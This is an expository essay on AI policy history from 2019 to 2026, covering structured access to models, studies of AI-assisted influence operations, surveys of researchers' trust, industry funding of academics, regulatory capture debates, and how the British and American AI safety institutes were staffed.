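In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a different way of handling dangerous models. The developer never hands over the model. Instead, users send requests to it through a controlled interface, usually a cloud service, and receive only the results. The developer has to restrict what people can use the system for and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it.

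Earlier debates had treated a model as information, which a developer either shares or keeps. Shevlane points out that a model is also a tool, and people can use a tool without owning it. A developer that offers its model through a cloud service can later change the rules or cut off a customer, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in this way, but developers' release decisions varied widely. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 leading language models released or announced between 2020 and 2022. Five were private, three were available only through an interface, three were free for anyone to download, and Meta offered one under a restrictive licence. A propagandist whom one company turned away could therefore use another company's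 model.

An interface also makes research harder, because researchers can't easily replicate or improve a model when they see only its answers. It also leaves open how much outside testers should be able to see, which became a central issue once companies invited them in before release. Screening customers has limits too. Goldstein and colleagues expected marketing firms to get access for legitimate work, but some marketing firms also run covert political campaigns.

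### Ways to check a company's claims

Someone who uses a model through an interface has to trust much of what the developer says about the underlying system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already examined how companies could make claims about their systems that outsiders can check. Brundage and Avin are its first two listed authors, as they were for the misuse report. The 2020 paper focuses on claims that a system is safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy, and proposes three sets of mechanisms.

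- Institutions: audits by third parties, red-team exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of reports about AI incidents.
- Software: audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system, better methods for interpreting what models do, and techniques for training on data without exposing it.
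- Hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and more computing power for academics.

Companies adopted red-team exercises most readily, and outside testing followed. The Partnership on AI launched a public database of AI incidents in late 2020, and in 2021 Twitter offered rewards to people who found bias in its image-cropping software. It is hard to know how much of this the report caused. Red teams and bounties were easy to recommend partly because computer security firms had used them for years.

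The report has nearly 60 authors from companies, universities and think tanks. The list shows that the organisers could get people at competing institutions to contribute, and it makes the report hard to dismiss as one company's lobbying. It is weaker evidence of agreement, because being listed did not imply endorsing everything in the report, except for the primary authors. It also doesn't show who wrote what. The report mostly proposes voluntary steps for developers, though it acknowledges that the existence and enforcement of laws "matters greatly".

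### A think tank with its own engineers

Policy institutions could also hire staff able to test models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in Washington in 2019, employed data scientists and engineers alongside its security analysts. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, about five times what it and Musk had together put into the 2015 grants competition. The grant let CSET hire technical staff without finding a client for every project, but its reliance on one large funder later drew criticism.

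Worries about GPT-2 led directly to a CSET study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), in which Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova examined how language models could aid a disinformation campaign. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate several news outlets and had GPT-3 write articles in the style of sources such as *The Epoch Times*. Goldstein and colleagues cite these experiments as preliminary evidence that a general-purpose model can slant the news without special training.

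Musser then worked on whether a propagandist would save money by using such a model. Suppose a campaign needs *n* posts and pays its staff an hourly wage *w*. If a person can write L_h posts an hour, the campaign costs

*n* · *w* / L_h.

Alternatively, a model writes the posts and a person reviews them. Each post costs *c* to generate, the reviewer gets through L_r posts an hour, and only a fraction *p* are usable, so the campaign has to generate *n*/*p* posts. The cost becomes

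(*n* / *p*) · (*c* + *w* / L_r).

When *c* is close to zero, using the model is cheaper if L_r / L_h is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model is cheaper if a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. If a hypothetical worker earns $10 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, each post costs $1. If the same worker reviews 100 machine-written posts an hour and keeps 20, each usable post costs 50 cents.

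The formula is useful for policy because governments and companies can influence some of its terms. Propagandists barred from a company's model may have to pay for another or train their own, which raises *c*. A model that often refuses or botches the task lowers *p*. But once a good model is free to download, *c* falls to little more than the price of electricity. The value of restricting access therefore depends on how good the public alternatives are, and Musser planned further work on that question.

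### The influence operations study

Musser's calculation appears in Goldstein and colleagues' joint study of influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to sway a target audience's opinions. CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated such operations, circulated a draft and then held a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning. Brundage and Avin took part, as did Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2. The report came out in January 2023, with a note that it did not represent the participants' consensus.

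The paper does not list which of its six authors did what, but their backgrounds suggest a rough division of labour. Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta had studied real campaigns at Stanford. Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel worked at OpenAI, which was developing the technology. Musser and Sedova brought CSET's earlier work on disinformation and costs. The institutions were not entirely separate, however. Goldstein moved from Stanford to CSET during the project, and Sedova left CSET for the US government. Helen Toner, a senior CSET staff member who is now its executive director, joined OpenAI's board in 2021.

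The paper forecast who would run campaigns, how they would behave and what they would publish. It predicted that lower costs would attract more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire, and suggested that chatbots might try to persuade people one at a time. It also predicted that messages would become more convincing, especially from foreigners who didn't know the target culture well, and harder to spot, because investigators often caught campaigns by finding the same text pasted across many accounts.

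The study then breaks a campaign into four things that a propagandist needs, each of which somebody could interrupt.

| What the propagandist needs | Stage of intervention | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that writes realistic text | Design and construction | Build models whose output is detectable | Most developers have to take part, or propagandists will switch models |
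| Access to the model | Model access | Set stricter rules for users | Burdens legitimate users and doesn't affect public models |
| A way to spread the text | Content dissemination | Platforms and AI companies work together to identify it | Doesn't cover platforms that stay out |
| An audience that believes it | Belief formation | Teach people to judge sources | People may start to distrust genuine news |

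Goldstein and colleagues assessed each measure by whether engineers could build it, whether institutions would adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would help. No measure did well on all four criteria. One idea was to put specially altered text on the internet so that future models trained on it would produce detectable output. A similar method had worked with images, even when only 1% of the training data was altered, but short texts have less room than images for hidden patterns. The idea also raises a policy problem, because a government or company would have to post large amounts of material in secret, and it isn't clear what would give it the right to do so.

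The joint format probably made it easier to describe options than to choose between them. The authors chose not to endorse specific measures and left open whether governments should force companies to adopt any. They were more direct about wanting social media companies and AI developers to work together, because a social media company can't easily tell which model wrote a suspicious post, and AI developers often don't know enough about how people abuse their products.

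Evidence already supported some of the forecasts when the report came out. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there. In another experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others.

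A major unknown in the report was when a free, easy-to-use tool for writing with a leading model would appear. OpenAI answered that question by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about six weeks before the report was published. Publication came fifteen months after the workshop.

Evidence from real campaigns came in May 2024, when OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert operations that were using its models to produce comments and articles in several languages. Two came from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one from an Israeli company. The Israeli case fits the forecast about campaigns for hire, and the others fit the expectation that existing propagandists would use models to produce more text. But OpenAI reported that none of the five appeared to have meaningfully enlarged its audience by using the models.

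In an experiment, GPT-3 had written propaganda nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, but the participants had to read it. On a social network, a propagandist must first get people's attention, which suggests that distribution, the third stage in the table, was a bigger obstacle than writing. However, OpenAI could count only the operations it caught on its own service, so its figures would have missed any campaign that ran a downloaded model.

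## 2019 to 2026: surveys and studies of trust, funding and co-authorship

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked machine learning researchers what they should publish and which organisations they trusted to manage AI. A group of policy researchers began the survey in September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

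### Whom machine learning researchers trusted

The team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and promised one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Of those emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five organisations, chosen at random from a longer list, and rated how much they would trust each one to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

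Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, averaging above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, and the Partnership on AI, which was then working with OpenAI on publication norms, scored 1.89. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other companies, and trusted Facebook least among the American ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring scientific bodies had little part in developing or managing AI.

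Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a trust score of 0.73, while a 2018 sample of 2,000 American adults gave it 1.56. A think tank that advises defence ministries may therefore find it harder than a university does to recruit machine learning researchers. Much would depend on the project, since 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Some 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on such weapons. Survey answers don't commit respondents to act, but about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against a Pentagon project in 2018, and Google did not renew the contract.

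Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Most respondents would therefore not have seen OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as a breach of scientific duty, although on average they wanted to encourage researchers to share models. Academics' and company researchers' answers did not differ significantly.

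In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. But the 2019 questionnaire defined safety more broadly, to include making systems robust and trustworthy, so some of the increase may come from the change in definition.

Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so the survey is weaker evidence about company researchers, the group that policy institutions most need to work with. The survey is also old. It took place six months after OpenAI announced that it would stop being a pure non-profit, and before OpenAI had sold access to a model.

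No later survey of similar size appears to have repeated the questions about trust. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a much narrower subject, AI systems that might have experiences. About 250 AI researchers answered each policy question, on a scale from −2 to 2. They opposed a government ban (−0.91) and, more firmly, a policy of never regulating (−1.17), were almost evenly split on regulating now (−0.09), and favoured developers adopting safeguards now (0.79). These answers are about too unusual a subject to be generalized to AI regulation as a whole, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds broad support among AI experts for regulation and safety measures.

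Researchers have studied policymakers' opinions much less. The same review found only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, which asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles. That survey did not focus on where officials get their technical advice.

### What experts wanted AI companies to do

GovAI ran a smaller survey in the spring of 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, 51 (55.4%) replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

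The average rating was 1.39. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, hire outside auditors, restrict how people use models and run red-team exercises. Company staff agreed more on average than academics or people in civil society, but were less enthusiastic about telling governments about upcoming releases.

| Statement | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
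|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The differences on individual statements were not statistically significant, and with 25 respondents from companies and 13 from universities, they could easily be due to chance. The difference in overall averages was significant, but the test treated each rating as a separate observation even though every respondent gave at least 30 ratings. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

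The choice of experts made agreement likely. Schuett and colleagues picked people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledge that the list probably favoured people they knew. They also held a workshop for the same experts on how companies could adopt such practices, and reminded those attending to fill in the survey, so some may have answered after discussing the subject with them. The statements were also general, which made them easier to agree with. Nearly everyone favours third-party audits, but it is harder to agree on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who can stop publication. Schuett and colleagues call the abstract wording "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of popular practices later. This is reasonable, but companies and outsiders are most likely to disagree about those details.

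### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured actual collaboration across the split between AI safety, which deals with controlling powerful systems and preventing catastrophe, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. Both groups advise governments, and a policy institution that knows only one of them will get an incomplete picture.

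Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled authors as safety or ethics researchers by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp. Moving from co-author to co-author, they could connect only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random across the same network.

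They also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Any co-authorship network relies heavily on its most prolific members, and the split between safety and ethics adds only a little to that reliance. The headline figure also understates how much the camps overlap, since 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both.

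The study also leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, where joint policy work usually appears. The 2018 report on malicious uses and the study of influence operations were not conference papers, so a similar count would miss them. The study does not sort authors by employer either, so it cannot show how often think-tank staff write with company researchers.

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They try to explain what holds this community together by examining four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and still read the network's forums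 for technical ideas. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them.

This fits the record of the 2015 grants, when the same people served as funders, reviewers and grantees. It also suggests that the experts from companies, universities and think tanks in GovAI's survey may agree partly because they learned the subject from the same people. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. AI ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and favourite texts, and without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths.

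### Obstacles named in Stockholm

The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, held a two-day summit in Stockholm for researchers and people from think tanks, civil society and government. Participants presented projects and said where they needed help. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, wrote an account of the discussions.

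Alayande said the biggest gap was between researchers and policymakers. Organisers of AI policy meetings too often leave out legislators and officials, and the resulting research is hard to act on. But inviting them is controversial because some researchers fear for their neutrality. Academics have more reason to publish than to explain their findings to a wider audience, and governments are poor at pulling academic research together for their own use. Both sides are also short of time.

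The proposed remedies included placing AI researchers inside governments, training scientists to write short briefs, and building a shared library with research for policymakers and policy documents for researchers. Alayande would rather use existing university fellowships and exchange schemes than start new ones, which seems wise if people are already overworked. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't record how many others agreed. The worry about neutrality raised in Stockholm was about governments, but most research on independence has looked at companies.

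### Company money in universities

A policy institution that distrusts company researchers can turn to academics, but many of them have taken company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla used published CVs and websites to check whether tenure-track computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

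They report that 52% of faculty with known funding had received such money. But they could not find enough information about 118 of the 267 people, so the true share could be from 29% to 73%.

| Faculty | Number | Share funded, where known | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 71% |

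Faculty who wrote about ethics were no more likely than other AI faculty to have had direct funding, so the table gives little support to the idea that companies single out potential critics for grants. The table does show that an official looking for an academic AI expert without such funding would have a fairly short list.

Abdalla and Abdalla also counted looser ties, such as a company-funded doctorate, a consulting job or an internship. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had some link to the industry. However, the measure gives a summer internship from ten years ago the same weight as a large current grant.

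Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that drew attention away from smoking, including a project on whether keeping birds causes lung disease. Court cases later exposed the tobacco companies' motives. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have no comparable documents about technology companies and cannot prove intent. They argue that money can shift which questions academics study without anyone meaning it to, because academics apply for grants they expect to win. Google made a similar argument when it questioned a campaign group's work because Oracle, a competitor, paid for it.

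The study does not measure how funding affects researchers' conclusions. To do that, it would have to compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers on the same question, or those of the same researchers before and after a grant. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough and would rather separate academics from company money, or at least sharply limit it. They concede that serious critical work is nearly impossible without access to companies' systems, and they want laws that force companies to grant it.

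They are also sceptical of the Partnership on AI, which machine learning researchers had rated highly. Access Now, a human rights group, left it after concluding that it had not changed how its member companies behaved. Most of the 2019 respondents had probably never dealt with the Partnership when they rated it.

### Capture, and what companies tell regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how AI companies might do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned "cultural capture", which works through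 the industry's status. The experts mainly feared that the United States would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

These are informed opinions, and the counts measure how many people raised a subject, not how often capture happens. Wei and colleagues also accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking. Their remedies include building technical expertise in government and civil society and finding independent funding for AI research. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* goes further and recommends binding rules on contacts between governments and industry.

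In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the common theory that companies win by flooding regulators with technical evidence. American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule. The team used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

Businesses cited fewer sources than anyone except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited more than three times as many legal sources as single firms did, so some of industry's detailed argument may come from the associations.

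About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Across the whole collection, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

This is good evidence against the flooding theory for public comments, but companies can also lobby, testify or brief officials privately. Tran and colleagues note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. Citation counts also don't measure influence, since an official may learn more from one paragraph by an engineer who trained the model than from a comment with 40 footnotes.

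### The dispute over "Frontier AI Regulation"

The sharpest questions about joint authorship concern *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that governments would know what companies were building, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. Its 24 authors came from GovAI, the Brookings Institution, Cambridge's CSER and other policy and academic institutions, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the rules would have covered.

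The suspicion is understandable because a licence costs a large company little compared with its revenue but could keep out a start-up or a university group that publishes its models. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, describes how established firms gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. It adds that well-meaning campaigners can help these firms by persuading lawmakers to focus on potential harms, which leaves industry experts to shape the resulting rules. On this view, the policy institutions gave credibility to a proposal that would protect their co-authors' employers.

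Shared authorship can bias a paper even when company staff act in good faith. They can influence which risks the paper takes seriously and which remedies seem practical, and their co-authors may drop proposals they expect to cause an argument. OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 needed its written approval to publish, but co-authors who hope to write together again may be careful even without a contract.

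The argument for including company authors is that nobody else has the knowledge. Without them, a paper on regulating new models might propose tests that nobody could run, or miss a danger that engineers had already seen. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for Mila, suggests that only people close to the development of the most advanced systems may be able to anticipate new risks, but also warns against making companies the only judges of what regulators need to know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same predicament for lawmakers, who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant companies that have interests of their own.

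The recommendations alone can't show whether there was capture. The experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews mostly thought that companies wanted weak rules or none, whereas R Street argues that established companies benefit from strict ones. If both weak and strict rules count as evidence of capture, critics can find it in almost any proposal that company staff sign. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences doesn't by itself prove capture.

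The white paper's call for registration and reporting counts slightly against the suspicion, because company respondents to GovAI's survey two months earlier had been the least enthusiastic about notifying governments before a release. But the few employees who choose to write with policy researchers may not be typical of their companies. The author list also doesn't show who argued for what, since it includes anyone who contributed "substantive ideas and/or work".

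A fair test would have to separate the effect of company staff's knowledge from the effect of their control over the text. A funder could give two teams of policy researchers the same question and have the same company engineers brief both, but let the engineers co-write only one of the papers. Readers who didn't know which paper the engineers had co-written could judge how much each paper's recommendations would burden the companies, and independent specialists could look for technical mistakes. If the co-written papers consistently recommended lighter burdens and were no more accurate, the critics would be right about the effect of shared authorship. If the other papers contained errors that a briefing had failed to prevent, excluding company authors would make papers less accurate. A single pair of papers would prove little, because authors differ so much.

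Existing papers could provide evidence with less work. Policy institutions could keep successive drafts and record who asked for each change, and researchers could check whether a company later lobbied against measures its own staff had recommended.

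## 2022 to 2026: fellowships, secondments and government hiring

From 2022 on, donors and governments spent more on moving technical people into the offices of those who draft rules or vote on them. An engineer at a company can help write a policy paper without changing jobs, but someone in one of those offices still has to read it.

### How each route works

TechCongress, an American non-profit, has placed engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It trains fellows, then helps them find a post for one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon funds the fellows, and their host offices supervise them. Horizon says it takes no money from governments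 or companies and relies on foundations and individual donors, according to fundsforNGOs, a website for grant-seekers.

A posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) is a secondment in the strict sense, because the university or non-profit that lends an employee to a federal agency remains the employer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the person to have held a career position at the home organisation for at least 90 days, and everyone involved to sign a written agreement. The posting lasts up to two years, can be extended for two more, and ends automatically if the person leaves the home employer.

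AI companies can't lend staff in this way, because the rules allow only governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits to do so. A non-profit that depends on a technology billionaire's donations can qualify, but the agency borrowing its employee must certify that the non-profit's principal functions include advice, research or similar services for governments.

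The agency and the home organisation negotiate how to split the cost of a secondment. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined four agencies that seemed likely to use secondments often. The agencies had brought in scientists and professors to lead highly technical projects, and officials found secondments cheaper and easier to arrange than other ways of getting the same skills. Yet people seconded to each agency made up less than 1% of its civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020.

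Research fellows work outside government and write papers instead of drafting rules, but some later take government jobs. GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, runs three-month fellowships in which people from technical and other backgrounds try out policy research under supervision. RAND has a larger programme, and Open Philanthropy provided much of its funding.

In direct hiring, the government pays the salary itself and the new employee usually gives up the old job.

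| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Length | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, Horizon | A non-profit, from donations | The host office | One or two years | The fellow has to find a new job |
| IPA posting | The agency and the home employer, in shares they negotiate | The agency | Up to two years, or four with an extension | The person can return to the home employer |
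| GovAI or RAND research fellowship | The institution, largely from donations | The institution | Three months at GovAI | Some fellows move into government or a think tank |
| Direct hiring | The government | The government | Fixed-term or permanent | The person can stay, or go back to industry |

Most of the controversy has been about the first two rows, where officials direct someone whose salary comes partly or wholly from elsewhere. Direct hiring avoids that problem, but the government has to compete with AI companies for staff.

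### Britain hires its own researchers

The British government tried direct hiring on a larger scale than any other government. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, to chair a new Foundation Model Taskforce. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised an initial £100 million and compared the taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the country's Covid vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

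Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. Its first progress report began the case for recruitment by quoting Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said there was "no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce wrote that this could not remain true if society was to cope with the speed of progress.

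Hogarth started by recruiting advisers. According to the Taskforce's first progress report, its advisory board included AI researchers and people from Britain's national security community. Among the researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later split off. Matt Clifford, the vice chair, was also one of the prime minister's representatives for that autumn's international AI safety summit. Advisers can keep a university chair or run another organisation, which makes famous people easier to recruit but limits how much of the daily work they can do.

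Full-time researchers were harder to recruit. In its second report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. It blamed the "ballooned" pay of machine learning researchers, the prestige of the leading AI organisations and how much researchers can learn there.

A civil service can rarely match AI companies' pay, so the Taskforce worked on providing model access and computing power. According to the Taskforce's report, companies had promised it deep access to their models, and the prime minister's data science team was helping to supply computing power for fine-tuning and for research on how models work inside. Without both, an experienced researcher who joined would have given up interesting experiments as well as money. The Taskforce also helped the technology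 department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer that did not launch until July 2025.

The approach produced quick results. By the end of October 2023, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in capacity, and he listed 11 partner organisations working on subjects such as biological and cyber security. He also counted 150 years of experience in frontier AI research across the team. That total doesn't show how experienced each member was, because 15 people with ten years each and 50 people with three years each would both produce it.

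The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute continued under the new government when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. With that change, ministers put more weight on crime and national security and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech.

The AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff and describes some of the senior ones as "alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, which suggests that they left those employers and are not on secondment. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came from Google DeepMind to become the institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI to become its chief technology officer. Leung had also co-founded GovAI, so she had worked in a policy institution, a company and a government within a few years.

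The institute remains part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but its founders designed it to operate like a start-up. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement closing on 30 August 2026, calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI, with "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. The institute wrote this description to recruit staff, so it is not independent evidence, and "best-funded" compares the institute with other governments' efforts and non-profits, not with the companies whose models it tests. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's new director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said that its staff had direct experience of the frontiers of AI and came from around the world.

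The institute says it also has over £15 million in grants for outside research. A grant lets the government use a university researcher's skills without asking the researcher to move to London or resign.

Hiring from companies creates conflicts of interest that are hard to measure. A tester who used to work at OpenAI knows where its safety claims are likely to be weak, but may also have friends there, hold shares in it or hope to return. A government can require staff to sell shares and to stay out of decisions about a former employer. But if it strictly kept them out of those decisions, it would lose much of the expertise it hired them for, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

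### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had promised the Taskforce. That year the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, asked Congress for 33 more posts at NIST for AI research, standards and testing.

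Its best-known recruit was Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. To take the government post, he resigned as a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

The appointment attracted hostile coverage because Christiano has publicly estimated about a 50% chance of disaster once AI reaches human-level intelligence. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented him as part of a movement that had shaped policy through RAND. However, a pessimistic forecast isn't a conflict of interest, and an institute that tests for dangerous capabilities would struggle to find qualified people with no views about the danger.

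Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Christiano for another reason. He complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that officials who might receive AI companies' confidential data had close ties to the dominant firms (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He named Christiano and Tantum Collins, a White House official who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz called Christiano the head of the institute, but its director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had come from the White House.

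Cruz included these two examples in a letter about outside groups paying government staff, but both men had changed employers, and he gave no evidence that anyone but the government was paying them. Past employment and current outside pay can both compromise an official, but they need different remedies. A rule requiring donors to disclose whom they pay would not cover someone who had left a company but still owned its shares.

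In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Britain had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but its new name emphasised threats, while the American one emphasised helping companies. An election can change an institute's purpose after technical staff have joined to work on catastrophic risks.

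### The argument over Horizon's fellows

In October 2023 the American news organisation Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

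Critics alleged a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. They feared that the fellows would direct legislators towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

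Horizon's statement that it takes no corporate money answers part of this complaint, because a foundation doesn't profit from a weak law as a company does. But a donor who owns shares in an AI company might, and a foundation can want a particular policy for reasons unrelated to profit. The more convincing form of the complaint is that one funder, with one view of which risks matter most, paid for so many of the few people on Capitol Hill who understood the subject. Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of the think tanks whose papers these fellows were likely to read.

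Lazzaro called the operation covert, which seems too strong, since Horizon publishes a list of its fellows that Cruz later cited. But a citizen who met a senator's AI adviser would not have known who was paying the adviser. The fear about distant risks also fits Blumenthal's case poorly, because he wanted licences, which would have placed immediate duties on AI companies. People who think licences protect big companies from smaller rivals would draw the opposite conclusion from his proposal.

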